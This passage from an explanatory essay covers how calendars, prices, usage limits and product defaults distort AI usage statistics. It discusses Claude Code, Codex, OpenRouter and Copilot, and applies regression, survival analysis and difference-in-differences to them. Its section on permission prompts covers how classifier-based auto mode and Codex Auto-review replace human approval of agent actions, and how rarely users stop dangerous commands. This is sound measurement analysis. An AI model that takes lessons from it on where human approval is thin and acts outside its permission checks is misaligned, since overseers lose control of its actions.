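The timing doesn't fit especially well either. Many offices reopened on Monday, January 5. Anthropic plots a seven-day rolling average, and if each point covers the previous seven days, the average no longer included the holidays by January 11. Students who went back later could account for some of the delay.

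Ordinary weekends offer a better test. Weekend coding includes more games and trading projects, many of which are presumably hobbies. If hobby projects produce longer turns, the longest turns should also have been longer on Saturdays and Sundays in October. The rolling average smooths out this pattern, but Anthropic could check for it in daily figures. Ordinary weekends would also be unaffected by any changes to usage limits over the holidays.

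### Did ChatGPT use collapse in June 2025?

In August 2025, Futurism reported a steep drop in ChatGPT use when American schools closed for the summer. It cited a peak of 97.4 billion tokens on May 27 and daily averages of 79.6 billion in May and 36.7 billion in June, a fall of 54%. *ChatGPT use is picking up again* (Giles, 2025) added that use stayed low through July and was recovering as the new school year approached. TechRadar's *ChatGPT registers huge surge in traffic as schools (and classes) resume* (2025) reported 78.3 billion tokens on September 18.

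These figures count tokens that OpenAI's models processed for customers of OpenRouter, the service for developers that Aubakirova and colleagues studied. They don't include use of the ChatGPT app. When a student asks ChatGPT for help with an essay, the request goes straight to OpenAI. Futurism acknowledged that OpenRouter's figures don't cover every ChatGPT user, but a bigger sample of OpenRouter traffic would still exclude requests made in the app.

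There is good evidence that students use ChatGPT less during holidays. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 10,536 messages donated by 36 undergraduates, and Futurism reports that activity was especially low during spring break and summer. *From Search to GenAI Queries* (2026) found that US search interest in ChatGPT within the science category also followed the academic year. But a sample of only students can't show what share of ChatGPT's total use comes from them.

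School holidays are a weak explanation for the fall on OpenRouter. Even if every student stopped using it, students would have had to generate at least 54% of May's tokens to cause the 54% drop on their own. That is hard to believe of a service for developers, when coursework made up only 19% of conversations in Claude's chat product that November. American schools and universities also finish on dates spread over several weeks, so usage should decline gradually as they close. Some homework apps may use OpenRouter, but they probably account for a small part of the drop.

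A temporary surge in use of one model is the most convincing explanation for the fall in June. BestHub's *What 2025's AI API Market Data Reveals*, a blog post about the market for model access, says that use of OpenAI's cheap GPT-4o mini was volatile and spiked in May. If a few developers ran very large jobs that month, June was a return to normal. BestHub guesses that OpenAI's marketing caused the spike but gives no evidence, and the post is a weak source even for the spike itself. Removing GPT-4o mini from OpenRouter's May and June totals would show how much of the fall remained.

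Developers may also have switched to other companies' models, which OpenRouter makes easy. This plausibly explains part of the fall, since Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were gaining loyal users in May and June. Total traffic across all models would help to test this, because use of rival models should have fallen too if students had stopped working, whereas switching would have increased it.

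Weekend dips in use, which Futurism also noticed, are little help in telling students from software companies, because businesses produce them too. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that requests to hosted models had more concentrated peaks on weekdays, probably largely because of batch jobs and automated workflows. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) found that a university's AI tutor was busiest on Tuesdays and quietest on Sundays.

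The September recovery is weak evidence for a school effect because it compares the busiest day since the summer slowdown with June's daily average. New models also contributed to the increase. TechRadar reports that GPT-5, released in August, accounted for 18.7 billion of that day's 78.3 billion tokens. That is up to 45% of the increase over June's average, though some of those tokens probably replaced use of older OpenAI models. A model release can easily affect usage more than a school holiday does. Willison (2024) reports that OpenAI confirmed the number of tokens processed by its API doubled in about five weeks after GPT-4o mini came out in the summer of 2024.

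Website visits are a more direct measure of ChatGPT use. Pastis (2023), in *ChatGPT suddenly ‘isn’t booming anymore,’ Google A.I. researcher says*, reports the analytics firm Similarweb's estimate that visits fell by 9.7% in June 2023. June is a day shorter than May, so visits per day fell by about 6.7%, an eighth of the OpenRouter drop. School holidays could plausibly cause a dip of that size, but so could people moving to the iPhone app, which OpenAI had launched in May. Similarweb's web figures exclude apps, as Epoch AI notes.

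François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, blamed ChatGPT's 2023 dip on summer vacation. He also told Pastis that the dip suggested adoption was stagnating, because rapid growth normally hides seasonal changes. But a seasonal dip shows only that growth was too slow to offset it that month. If underlying use grows by 5% a month and summer reduces it by 10%, the total falls by 5.5%, since 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945. ChatGPT later gained hundreds of millions of users.

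### A regression for the calendar

With enough daily data, an analyst can estimate the effects of the calendar and the longer trend together:

yₜ = a + bt + Σ_d w_d D_dt + hHₜ + sSₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the usage figure on day t, a is a constant, and b is the trend per day. D_dt equals 1 if day t falls on weekday d and 0 otherwise, and w_d is that weekday's difference from Monday. Hₜ marks public holidays that fall on weekdays, and Sₜ is the share of students in term. The coefficients h and s measure the effects of holidays and terms, and eₜ is the remaining error.

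In the earlier example, the weekend terms and the holiday term would each be 15 points. The regression would then predict 41.4% for the week with the holiday, so the extra two points wouldn't count toward the trend. The trend b can still reflect new users, new tasks or a better model, because the equation adjusts only for the calendar.

Using the logarithm of y usually makes sense for growing quantities such as token counts, because weekends tend to reduce use by a percentage rather than a fixed number of tokens. The analyst should also allow for errors that persist from day to day, since an outage or a popular video can affect a whole week. Treating those seven days as independent evidence makes the estimates look too precise.

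*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a study of workers using Microsoft's Copilot, included a separate term for every calendar week in one of its regressions. These terms absorb the effects of holidays and outages without anyone having to list them. A regression with weekly terms suits comparisons between users, but it can't measure the average effect of a new model that reached everyone in the same week, because the terms absorb that too.

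A single set of seasonal terms may fit very few users well. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (2026) compared network traffic at 280 institutions during the summer recess and during teaching. Traffic was significantly lower in the recess at 51.8% of them and significantly higher at 17.1%. Six institutions produced half of all traffic. An AI company could fit the regression separately for students, office workers and automated API customers. It would also need to update the weekday terms if its users spread to lower-income countries, where Claude usage shifts less at weekends.

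### Seven-day averages

A seven-day moving average is simpler and removes any fixed weekly pattern, because every window contains each weekday once. It doesn't remove the effects of holidays or school terms. In the example, a single holiday raises seven consecutive values by two points each, so one unusual day looks like an unusual week. The average also spreads a sudden jump over seven days, which makes the jump harder to date.

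### Why one year isn't enough

A moving average can't separate a yearly cycle from a trend. A regression can't either if it has only one year of data and no other information about the seasons, because each part of the year occurs only once. A rise from June to December could then be growth, an annual winter increase or both.

Growth measured over part of a year can misrepresent the full year. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) found that average internet traffic worldwide grew by 3.4% in the first half of 2023 and 14.3% in the second. Together these give 18% for the year, but extending the first half's growth to a full year gives about 7%, and extending the second half's gives 31%. In South America, traffic grew faster in the first half (42.5%) than in the second (17.1%), so a correction based on the worldwide pattern would have made the South American trend less accurate.

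When a dataset covers between one and two years, only some months repeat. Eighteen months of data starting in January include two springs but only one autumn, so the estimated autumn effect depends on assuming that the trend measured from the other months continued unchanged. If a better model came out that September, the regression could count its effect as a normal autumn increase. Two full years repeat every month once, but checking whether the seasonal cycle is stable takes at least a third year.

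Differences between countries' school calendars can help sooner. If one country's students are on break while another's are in term, an analyst can compare usage in the two countries on the same dates, as with the coursework figures. A model released in both countries affects usage in both, so its effect cancels out if users respond similarly.

### Year-on-year comparisons

Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes a stable yearly cycle, but it works less well when holidays move. Lunar New Year fell on February 17 in 2026 and falls on February 6 in 2027, so repeating Anthropic's February 5–12 sample in 2027 would include a major holiday that the original did not.

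An unusual month also distorts the comparison a year later. Suppose OpenAI's models had processed 100 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter in both May and June 2026. Year-on-year growth would have been 26% in May and 172% in June, only because daily volume was much higher in May 2025 than in June 2025.

Year-on-year comparisons can mislead when the mix of users changes, even if neither month is unusual. Suppose students send 30 million messages a day during term and none in July, while everyone else sends 70 million a day all year. The following year, students send 20 million during term and everyone else sends 180 million. Total daily use doubles between the two Novembers, from 100 million to 200 million messages. It grows by 157% between the two Julys, from 70 million to 180 million, because the summer dip has shrunk.

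## Prices, plans and usage limits

Price affects usage figures by changing how much people use a product, which model they choose, and which users stay. Unlike school holidays, which return every year, a price change may happen only once, so another year of data won't reveal its effect.

Suppose a company doubles the price of its best model without changing any of its models. Total use falls as people ration their requests. The success rate may fall too, because some users move hard tasks to a cheaper model. If the heaviest users cancel, the longest runs disappear from the log.

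### Price elasticity

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in use caused by a 1% change in price:

ε = Δln Q / Δln p

Here Q is the number of tokens used and p is the price per token. If ε is −0.5, a 1% price cut raises use by about 0.5%. If ε is below −1, a price cut raises total spending.

Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's usage on OpenRouter against the average price customers paid for it. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more usage, which would be an elasticity of about −0.05 to −0.07. They concluded that demand is fairly insensitive to price, although they did not formally analyze causes.

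A comparison across models can't show what a price cut would do, because better models tend to cost more. Suppose model A costs $1 per million tokens and handles 100 billion tokens a week, while a much better model B costs $10 and handles 90 billion. Comparing them gives a price elasticity of about −0.05. But each model's true elasticity could be −1, with B so good that it would handle 900 billion tokens a week at A's price. Halving B's price would then double its use, not raise it by the 3% that the comparison predicts.

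Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, dealt with this by comparing prices for the same model. Several companies may host the same open-weight model (one anyone can download) and charge different prices for it. The estimated elasticity was −0.55 before they accounted for differences between models and −1.08 afterwards. It was −1.11 when they compared hosts of the same model on the same day and adjusted for lasting differences between hosts.

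These larger estimates partly measure switching between hosts. A customer who moves to a cheaper host raises that host's total without using any more AI. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some customers, partly by price. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect total demand to respond to price much less than their estimates suggest.

Another approach is to follow one model as its price changes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports an elasticity of about −0.7 across models on OpenRouter, but only about −0.36 within the same model over time. The within-model estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so it is compatible with anything from no response to an elasticity of about −0.8.

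Estimates of how price affects usage are imprecise partly because companies rarely change a model's list price. For models with closed weights, the price changed in only 4.8% of monthly observations. The price of a given level of capability still fell by about 70% a year, because companies kept releasing new models that were cheaper for their quality. In usage data, a price cut therefore often happens on the same day as a new model's release.

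Suppose a new model costs half as much per token as its predecessor, and token use doubles. The lower price would explain a 28% rise if the price elasticity of demand is −0.36, and the entire doubling if it is −1.11. If the model is cheaper because it is more efficient, price is a mediator, and its effect on use is part of the model's total effect. If the company cut the price only to win customers, price is a confounder.

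The price people pay can also fall without any change in list prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) analyzes 380 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use from January 2024 to April 2026. Requests in which the model called an external tool grew from almost none to roughly half of all tokens, but their share of spending grew more slowly because the price per token fell. The paper links this partly to caching, which gives customers a discount on text the model has already processed. An agent that rereads the same instructions at every step uses many of these cheap tokens, so its token count can grow much faster than the new work it does.

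### When people choose Opus

Price also affects which model people use. In February 2026, paying users of Claude's chat product chose Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 51% of their usage. The share was 55% for computer and mathematical tasks and 45% for educational ones. Across occupations, the share was 1.5 percentage points higher for every extra $10 an hour that US workers earn for the task. In the API, the increase was 2.8 points.

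API customers pay more per token for Opus, which gives them a direct reason to save it for valuable work. Chat subscribers pay a flat fee, but Opus uses more tokens than the other models. Anthropic suggests that some subscribers may use the cheaper Sonnet for simple tasks to avoid reaching their limits, and that students may be especially careful with their usage. It also suggests that Sonnet may already handle most educational tasks easily, in which case students would have little reason to choose Opus even without limits.

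The steeper slope in the API doesn't prove that price matters more there, because a developer setting up an automated workflow has more reason to compare models than someone typing a single question.

If usage limits influence which model subscribers choose, relaxing them could change a model's success rate. Suppose Opus succeeds at 30 of 60 hard tasks and 36 of 40 easy ones, for an overall rate of 66%. The company then raises its limits, and subscribers give Opus another 60 easy tasks that they used to give Sonnet. If Opus still succeeds at 90% of easy tasks, its overall rate rises to 75% even though the model hasn't improved.

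### Usage limits as censoring

A limit can also hide how long a run would have lasted. The log records

T = min(W, L)

where W is the length of the run without a limit and L is the longest run the limit permits. Statisticians call this *censoring*. When a limit stops a run at 40 minutes, the analyst knows only that it would have lasted at least that long.

Suppose a product stops every run at 40 minutes and then raises the limit to 60. Users start the same 1,000 runs before and after the change:

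| Length without a limit | Number of runs | Recorded with a 40-minute limit | Recorded with a 60-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 900 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 50 minutes | 60 | 40 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 40 | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |

The 99th percentile rises from 40 minutes to 60 and the average from 13 to 14.4, while the median stays at 10. Neither the model nor the work has changed. Claude Code's turn durations also had a steady median and a rising tail, so that pattern alone can't rule out looser limits as the cause.

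Usage limits on coding agents usually cap total use over several hours or a week, not the length of a single run. A run might therefore stop after five minutes because the user had almost no allowance left. If the user resumes the job when the allowance resets, the log may record one long job as two shorter runs.

### Estimating the length of interrupted runs

Survival analysis was developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive, and it suits runs that a limit cuts short. The standard method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, estimates the share of runs that last longer than time t:

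S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

The product covers every time up to t at which a run ends on its own. At each of those times, nᵢ is the number of runs still going and dᵢ is the number that end on their own. A run that hits a limit counts in nᵢ until the limit stops it, but never counts in dᵢ.

For example, suppose 100 runs start and 50 finish after 10 minutes. Limits stop another 20 at 20 minutes. Of the 30 that remain, 15 finish at 30 minutes and 15 continue. The estimated share lasting more than 30 minutes is

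(1 − 50/100) × (1 − 15/30) = 25%

Counting the 20 interrupted runs as finished gives 15%, and excluding them gives 19%. Both figures are too low if the interrupted runs would have continued like the others.

That assumption can fail because ambitious jobs use up an allowance faster, so limits may stop the runs that would have lasted longest. In the example, the true share could be anywhere from 15% (if all 20 interrupted runs were about to finish) to 35% (if all of them would have passed 30 minutes). Comparing runs on the same plan, with similar allowances left and similar rates of token use, makes the assumption more believable.

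The method also can't estimate anything beyond the longest permitted run. In the earlier table, it gives the same estimate under either limit, that 10% of runs last more than 40 minutes, which correctly shows no change. But data collected under the 40-minute limit can't show how many runs would have lasted more than 45 minutes.

To use survival analysis, a company has to record why each run ended. Anthropic's February study doesn't include usage limits in its list of ways a turn can end, so readers can't tell how many of the longest turns a limit cut off.

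### Changes to coding plans in 2025 and 2026

Companies have often changed the prices and limits of coding agents. On June 16, 2025, the code editor Cursor replaced the request limit on its Pro plan with a limit on computing, according to its post *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*. Cursor also removed the cap on tool calls per request. Removing the cap allowed longer runs, but the new limit gave users a reason to avoid them, since a long request now used more of their allowance than a short one. The average number of tool calls per request could therefore have moved in either direction.

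Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers on August 28, 2025. One cap covered all models and a separate one covered Opus 4 (The Decoder, 2025). Anthropic estimated that the limits would apply to less than 5% of subscribers and said that some people were running Claude Code 24 hours a day (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Limits that affect so few people can still lower the 99.9th percentile of turn duration, because those people may produce many of the longest turns. These limits began about a month before Anthropic's published series, so they may have lowered its starting point. But an unchanged limit can't by itself explain why turns then got longer.

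GitHub (2026) announced that it would charge for its Copilot assistant by tokens from June 1, 2026. Under the old system, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same amount. Monthly fees stayed the same, but users who ran out of allowance could no longer continue with a cheaper model. The cheaper model's share of use could therefore fall even if users' preferences had not changed.

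Existing Business and Enterprise customers effectively faced a second price change in September, when they began getting 37–44% less credit for the same fee. From June to August, GitHub had given Business customers $30 of credits per user per month instead of the standard $19, and Enterprise customers $70 instead of $39. A drop in usage after August could look like declining interest even if the reduction in credits caused it.

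Changes to prices, plans and limits also affect who appears in the data. Neowin's *It's official* (2026) reports that new sign-ups for several Copilot plans had paused before the billing announcement. That pause would have raised the average experience of Copilot's users. In May 2026, Anthropic put outside agent tools on a separate credit meter, and Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that this gave OpenAI a chance to attract heavy users to Codex. If those users switched, Claude's longest runs would get shorter and Codex's would get longer, even if neither company's models changed.

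### Doubled limits over the 2025 holidays

Anthropic raised its usage limits during the period covered by its turn-duration series. Anthropic's *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025) doubled the five-hour and weekly limits for individual Pro and Max subscribers from December 25 to 31, including in Claude Code. The duration of the longest turns peaked in early January and later declined. Anthropic suggested reasons for the decline but did not mention the promotion.

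The higher limits may have raised the peak by letting runs continue and by encouraging people to start bigger jobs. Like the holiday projects, they can't explain most of the increase. They also don't fit the timing of the decline well, because the promotion had dropped out of Anthropic's seven-day average by January 7, about a week before the decline began.

The promotion makes the hobby-project explanation harder to test, since people had more free time and higher usage limits in the same week. Anthropic could check how often subscribers reached their limits in early December. If they rarely did, doubling the limits probably had little effect on the longest turns.

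### Price changes that affect only some users

A price change that affects only some users can serve as a natural experiment if usage in the affected and unaffected groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The analyst can then compare the changes in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Users must not have chosen their group because of the new price, and the price change must not affect the comparison group indirectly.

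The holiday promotion excluded Team and Enterprise plans, but their users are a poor comparison group because offices close over the holidays while hobbyists have more time to code. Codex users wouldn't work either, because OpenAI doubled their limits until January 1, according to Geo News' *AI coding assistant Codex and Claude's usage limits increased amid Christmas holiday* (2025).

A later promotion offers a better test because it excluded Enterprise users, who can serve as a comparison group. Engadget's *Anthropic is doubling Claude's usage limits during off-peak hours* (2026) reports that from March 13 to 27, users on all other plans got double the five-hour limits outside 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays. An analyst could check whether the gap between peak and off-peak use changed more for these users than for Enterprise users. But some people may have postponed work to get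 the higher limits. If they moved 100 long runs from noon on a weekday to that evening, off-peak runs minus peak runs would rise by 200 even though the total stayed the same.

Copilot's annual subscribers are an imperfect comparison group for the June billing change. They kept the old request-based pricing until their plans expired, and they had chosen those plans before GitHub announced the change. But on the day the change took effect, GitHub also increased the number of requests it deducted when they used some models, so their prices changed too. They could also switch to monthly billing early, and those who expected to save money had the most reason to do so. Grouping people by the plan they had before the announcement would avoid that selection problem, but it wouldn't remove the effect of the annual subscribers' price increase.

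A natural experiment can also fail because prices barely change. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released models at about a tenth of its competitors' prices. Zhang and colleagues tried to use the release to estimate how demand responds to price, but competitors' list prices hardly moved. When they repeated the calculation for every eight-week window in their data, the elasticities were mostly of a similar size, and the DeepSeek window fell in the middle of the range. The original estimate therefore reflected the usual difference in use between expensive and cheap models, not a response to DeepSeek's prices.

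## Interfaces, defaults and the choice of product

When people switch products, perhaps to avoid a price rise, they may also change how much they delegate. In a chat app, people usually read each reply before they send another message, whereas a coding agent can edit files and run programs for an hour after one instruction. Switching products can therefore raise measured autonomy, just as changing settings can.

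### The same output in two products

In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic compared Claude Code with chat and Cowork, its agent for general office work. Claude Code conversations averaged 0.37 points higher on the five-point autonomy scale. They scored higher for 26 of 31 types of output, including scripts and code snippets, where the gap was 0.53 points.

About a third of the overall gap came from a different mix of outputs. The rest, roughly 0.25 points, came from people delegating more when they wanted the same type of output. For example, Anthropic says requests for blog posts and articles were similar in both places, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

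The choice of model doesn't explain the whole 0.37-point gap. Opus handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations, but among conversations that used Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model, which is plausible. But the difference between 0.37 and 0.26 doesn't measure the effect of using Opus. If Claude Code users save Opus for their biggest jobs, their Sonnet sessions contain the smaller ones, and the gap on comparable jobs could be wider than 0.26 points.

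The bigger problem is that people choose the product to suit the task. Someone who cares about every sentence of a blog post may open the chat app, while someone who wants a routine post written from a folder of notes may open Claude Code. Suppose careful posts score 2 for autonomy and routine posts score 4, whichever product people use. If 80% of the posts in chat are careful and 80% of those in Claude Code are routine, the averages are 2.4 and 3.6. The 1.2-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of posts in each product.

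Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users, linked to their usage, shows that choice of product and style of work are correlated. Among people in similar occupations, the share of sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men, and the share in which they handed over whole tasks was 7.3 points lower. People who like to work step by step may avoid Claude Code, or using it may make people more hands-off, and the survey is consistent with either explanation.

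A user may also have given more direction than a single prompt shows. Claude Code users can keep standing instructions in a file that the agent reads every session, and a script can start a session without anyone typing a prompt. Comparing blog posts that the same person wrote with both products would control for lasting differences between people, but not for their reasons for choosing a product for a particular post.

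Whatever its cause, the gap can distort a trend that combines products. If Claude Code's share of all conversations grew from 20% to 40%, the combined average would rise by about 0.07 points (0.2 × 0.37) even if autonomy stayed the same within each product. That is more than twice the rise in autonomy between Anthropic's November and February samples.

### Who approves each action

Defaults matter because many people never change them. Claude Code originally required user approval for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action instead, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had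 already set their own default.

The new default makes the auto-approval rate hard to compare before and after the change. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions were starting in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Suppose the other 75% used manual approval, and the new default moved 60% of those to auto mode. If the company counts auto mode as auto-approval, the rate rises from 25% to 70%. If it counts only the bypass mode, the rate stays at 25%, or falls if some people stop bypassing checks because auto mode interrupts them less than manual approval did.

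Splitting the data by permission mode doesn't solve the problem. Before August 14, manual sessions included those of everyone who had never opened the settings. Afterwards, they came increasingly from people who had chosen manual approval. A change in manual sessions could result from that selection alone.

The lost approvals may not have given users much control, so actions without human approval can rise a lot while users lose only a little control. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, though they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers stopped a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

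OpenAI's Codex shows how much a product change can affect a usage figure. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files and run local commands, and asks the user before acting outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, a feature OpenAI released in April that has a second agent decide whether to approve those actions instead. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed the user's approval without Auto-review, but only three stopped for the user with it. The average number of actions per human stop therefore rises from about 14 to about 3,333.

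Fewer permission prompts can even mean that an agent has less freedom. On November 6, 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a Claude Code setting that automatically denies any action that would have required a prompt and lets the turn continue. The agent then works without interruption but can do less than it could if a user were there to approve those actions.

Removing permission prompts can lengthen or shorten the recorded turns, depending on whether a prompt counts as the end of a turn in the log. Suppose a job takes 30 minutes of agent work, with a prompt every three minutes, and the user takes a minute to answer each of the nine prompts. If prompts end turns, removing them replaces ten three-minute turns with one 30-minute turn. If they don't, removing them shortens a single turn from 39 minutes, including the waiting, to 30.

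### Planning modes, subagents and background work

In a planning mode, the agent proposes a plan and the user approves or rejects it before the work begins. This moves human involvement to the start of a job. It can also change how often the agent asks questions, as Anthropic acknowledges in its February study. According to Anthropic's release notes for October 18, 2025, Claude would ask more questions in plan mode, so a rise in questions that month wouldn't show that the model had become better at recognizing its own uncertainty.

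When subagents work in the background, a turn can end before the job does, so one human instruction can cover more work than any single turn contains. Suppose an agent spends five minutes dividing up a task and its subagents then work for an hour. If the agent waits for them, the turn lasts 65 minutes. If they work in the background, the turn can end after five minutes, and another short turn follows when the results arrive. The `/goal` command, which Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) introduced in May, has a similar effect because it keeps Claude working across several turns until Claude meets a condition the user has set.

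The release notes give dates for many changes that could affect these measures. The effects in the right-hand column are predictions, because Anthropic has not published a separate estimate for each change.

| Date | Change to Claude Code | Possible effect on usage figures |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2025 | Long commands move to the background instead of being stopped | Fewer failed runs and less waiting |
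| October 18, 2025 | New question tool, with more questions in plan mode | More stops for clarification |
| November 14, 2025 | More git commands run without approval | Fewer permission prompts |
| December 10, 2025 | Agents and commands can run in the background and wake the main agent | Work continues after a turn ends |
| March 4, 2026 | Medium effort becomes the default for Opus 4.6 on Max and Team plans | Probably fewer tokens per request |
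| July 24, 2026 | Subagents can start their own subagents, up to three levels deep by default | More tokens and actions per prompt |
| August 13, 2026 | Most subagents in interactive sessions run in the background by default | Shorter turns for the main agent |
| August 14, 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default on three plans | Far fewer permission prompts |

The first four changes happened during the months when Claude Code's longest turns were getting longer. Anthropic names product improvements as one possible reason for the increase, but the published series doesn't show how much they contributed.

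The two August changes would be especially hard to separate by comparing July with September, because background subagents could shorten turns while auto mode removed reasons to stop. On August 14, Anthropic also removed Claude Code's to-do list tools for several newer models. If a log counts to-do list updates as actions, those models would appear to do less per prompt than before.

### Comparing the changes in two groups

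Auto mode's new default did not reach everyone at once. Enterprise customers kept the old default at first, so they can serve as a comparison group for difference-in-differences, the method introduced earlier for price changes. Suppose Enterprise customers kept the old default through September, and an analyst measures the share of turns that last more than ten minutes:

| | July | September | Change |
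|---|---|---|---|
| Team plan (new default) | 4.0% | 7.0% | +3.0 points |
| Enterprise plan (old default) | 3.0% | 4.5% | +1.5 points |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(7.0 − 4.0) − (4.5 − 3.0) = 1.5 points

The first subtraction removes anything about Team users that stays the same, such as their higher initial share of long turns. The second removes anything that changed both groups equally, including the August 13 background subagents if they had the same effect on both plans.

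This relies on the *parallel-trends assumption*, which here means that the Team figure would also have risen by 1.5 points without the new default. The assumption can't be tested directly because nobody can observe what would have happened, but earlier months can cast doubt on it. If the gap between the plans was one point in May, June and July, a gap of 2.5 points in September looks like an effect of the default. If the gap had already been widening by a quarter of a point each month, it would have reached 1.5 points by September anyway, and the estimated effect would shrink to one point.

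The estimated effect also depends on whether we assume the two groups would have grown by the same number of percentage points or by the same percentage. The Enterprise figure grew by 50%. If the Team figure would also have grown by 50%, it would have reached 6%, not 5.5%, and the effect would be one point. Both assumptions can't hold here because the groups started at different levels. Data from earlier months can help us choose between them. If the Team figure rose from 3% to 4% between May and July while the Enterprise figure rose from 2% to 3%, the percentage-point assumption fits better.

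The "before" period should end before people start responding to the change. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a 2021 survey of these methods, notes that they usually assume outcomes don't depend on future treatment. Anthropic announced the new default on August 7 and stopped charging Team users for the classifier's tokens the same day, so some of them may have switched before the default changed on August 14. Using July as the baseline, rather than the week before the change, avoids this problem.

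Not everyone on a Team plan used the new default, and Enterprise administrators could turn on auto mode themselves. The 1.5 points therefore measure the effect of changing the default, not of using auto mode. If the change moved 60% of Team turns and no Enterprise turns into auto mode, and had no effect on other turns, its average effect on the moved turns was 1.5 / 0.6 = 2.5 points.

Even with these complications, the comparison would be more informative than one between people who chose auto mode and people who didn't. Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests, but productive engineers may have been quicker to turn it on.

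### When groups get a feature at different times

Companies often release a feature in several stages. Auto mode first became available to Team users in late March 2026. Anthropic added the Pro plan in the week of May 18 and three outside cloud platforms in the week of June 1. Analysts usually study such a rollout with a *two-way fixed effects* regression:

Yᵢₜ = cᵢ + αₜ + βDᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the figure for group i at time t, cᵢ absorbs lasting differences between groups, and αₜ absorbs changes that affect all groups equally. Dᵢₜ equals 1 once group i has the feature and 0 before that. β is supposed to be the feature's effect, and eᵢₜ is the remaining error.

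With two groups and two periods, β is exactly the difference-in-differences estimate. With more periods, it can go badly wrong if the effect grows as people get used to the feature. Suppose 10% of turns would last over ten minutes without auto mode, and auto mode adds two points in a group's first month and six in its second. To keep the arithmetic short, the rollout here takes three months:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
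|---|---|---|---|
| Team (gets auto mode in month 2) | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| Pro (gets auto mode in month 3) | 10% | 10% | 12% |

Auto mode increased the figure every time, but the regression gives a β of zero because it averages two comparisons. From month 1 to month 2, Team rose by two points and Pro did not change, which correctly gives +2. From month 2 to month 3, Pro rose by two points and Team by four, which gives −2. The second comparison uses Team as the control group even though Team already has auto mode, so the growth in Team's effect is subtracted from Pro's.

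The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that β is generally a weighted average of such comparisons, including those that use groups already treated. In terms of the true effects, β in the example is

1 × 2 − ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 0

The six-point effect has a negative weight, so a larger benefit in Team's second month would make the feature look harmful. Adding cloud customers who stay at 10% throughout would raise that weight to zero and β to 2, which is still below the true average effect of 3.3.

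Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid this by estimating a separate effect for each group in each period. They define a group by when it first got the treatment, here auto mode. Without adjustments for users' characteristics, the effect for the group that started at time g, measured at time t, is

ATT(g,t) = (Ȳ_g,t − Ȳ_g,g−1) − (Ȳ_C,t − Ȳ_C,g−1)

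ATT stands for the average treatment effect on the treated, Ȳ is a group's average, and C is a control group that hasn't received the feature yet or never will. The formula subtracts C's change from group g's change, both measured since the last period before the rollout reached g. With cloud customers as the control, it correctly gives Team's effects as (12 − 10) − 0 = 2 and (16 − 10) − 0 = 6, and Pro's as (12 − 10) − 0 = 2.

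The analyst can then average these effects by how long each group has had the feature, which gives two points in the first month and six in the second. The six-point figure comes only from Team, so it may not apply to Pro users. Without the cloud customers, the analyst couldn't estimate Team's effect in month 3 this way, because everyone would have auto mode by then. A company that wants to measure long-term effects therefore needs to keep some users on the old version for longer.

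The method can also give more weight to control users who resemble the treated ones, so that trends need to be parallel only among similar users. It assumes that a treated group stays treated, but users can turn auto mode off, so an analyst should define treatment as having access to it.

The correction can change a conclusion. Callaway and Sant'Anna studied minimum-wage increases in US states between 2001 and 2007. They found no harm to teenage employment with a version of the usual regression, but a decrease with their own method. They advise caution about this result because their check of earlier periods gave evidence against parallel trends, even after they adjusted for states' characteristics.

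### Studies of coding tools

Researchers outside the companies that make coding tools have used these methods to study the tools. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that adopted coding agents at different times with similar control projects, dating adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) used a similar design to study Cursor.

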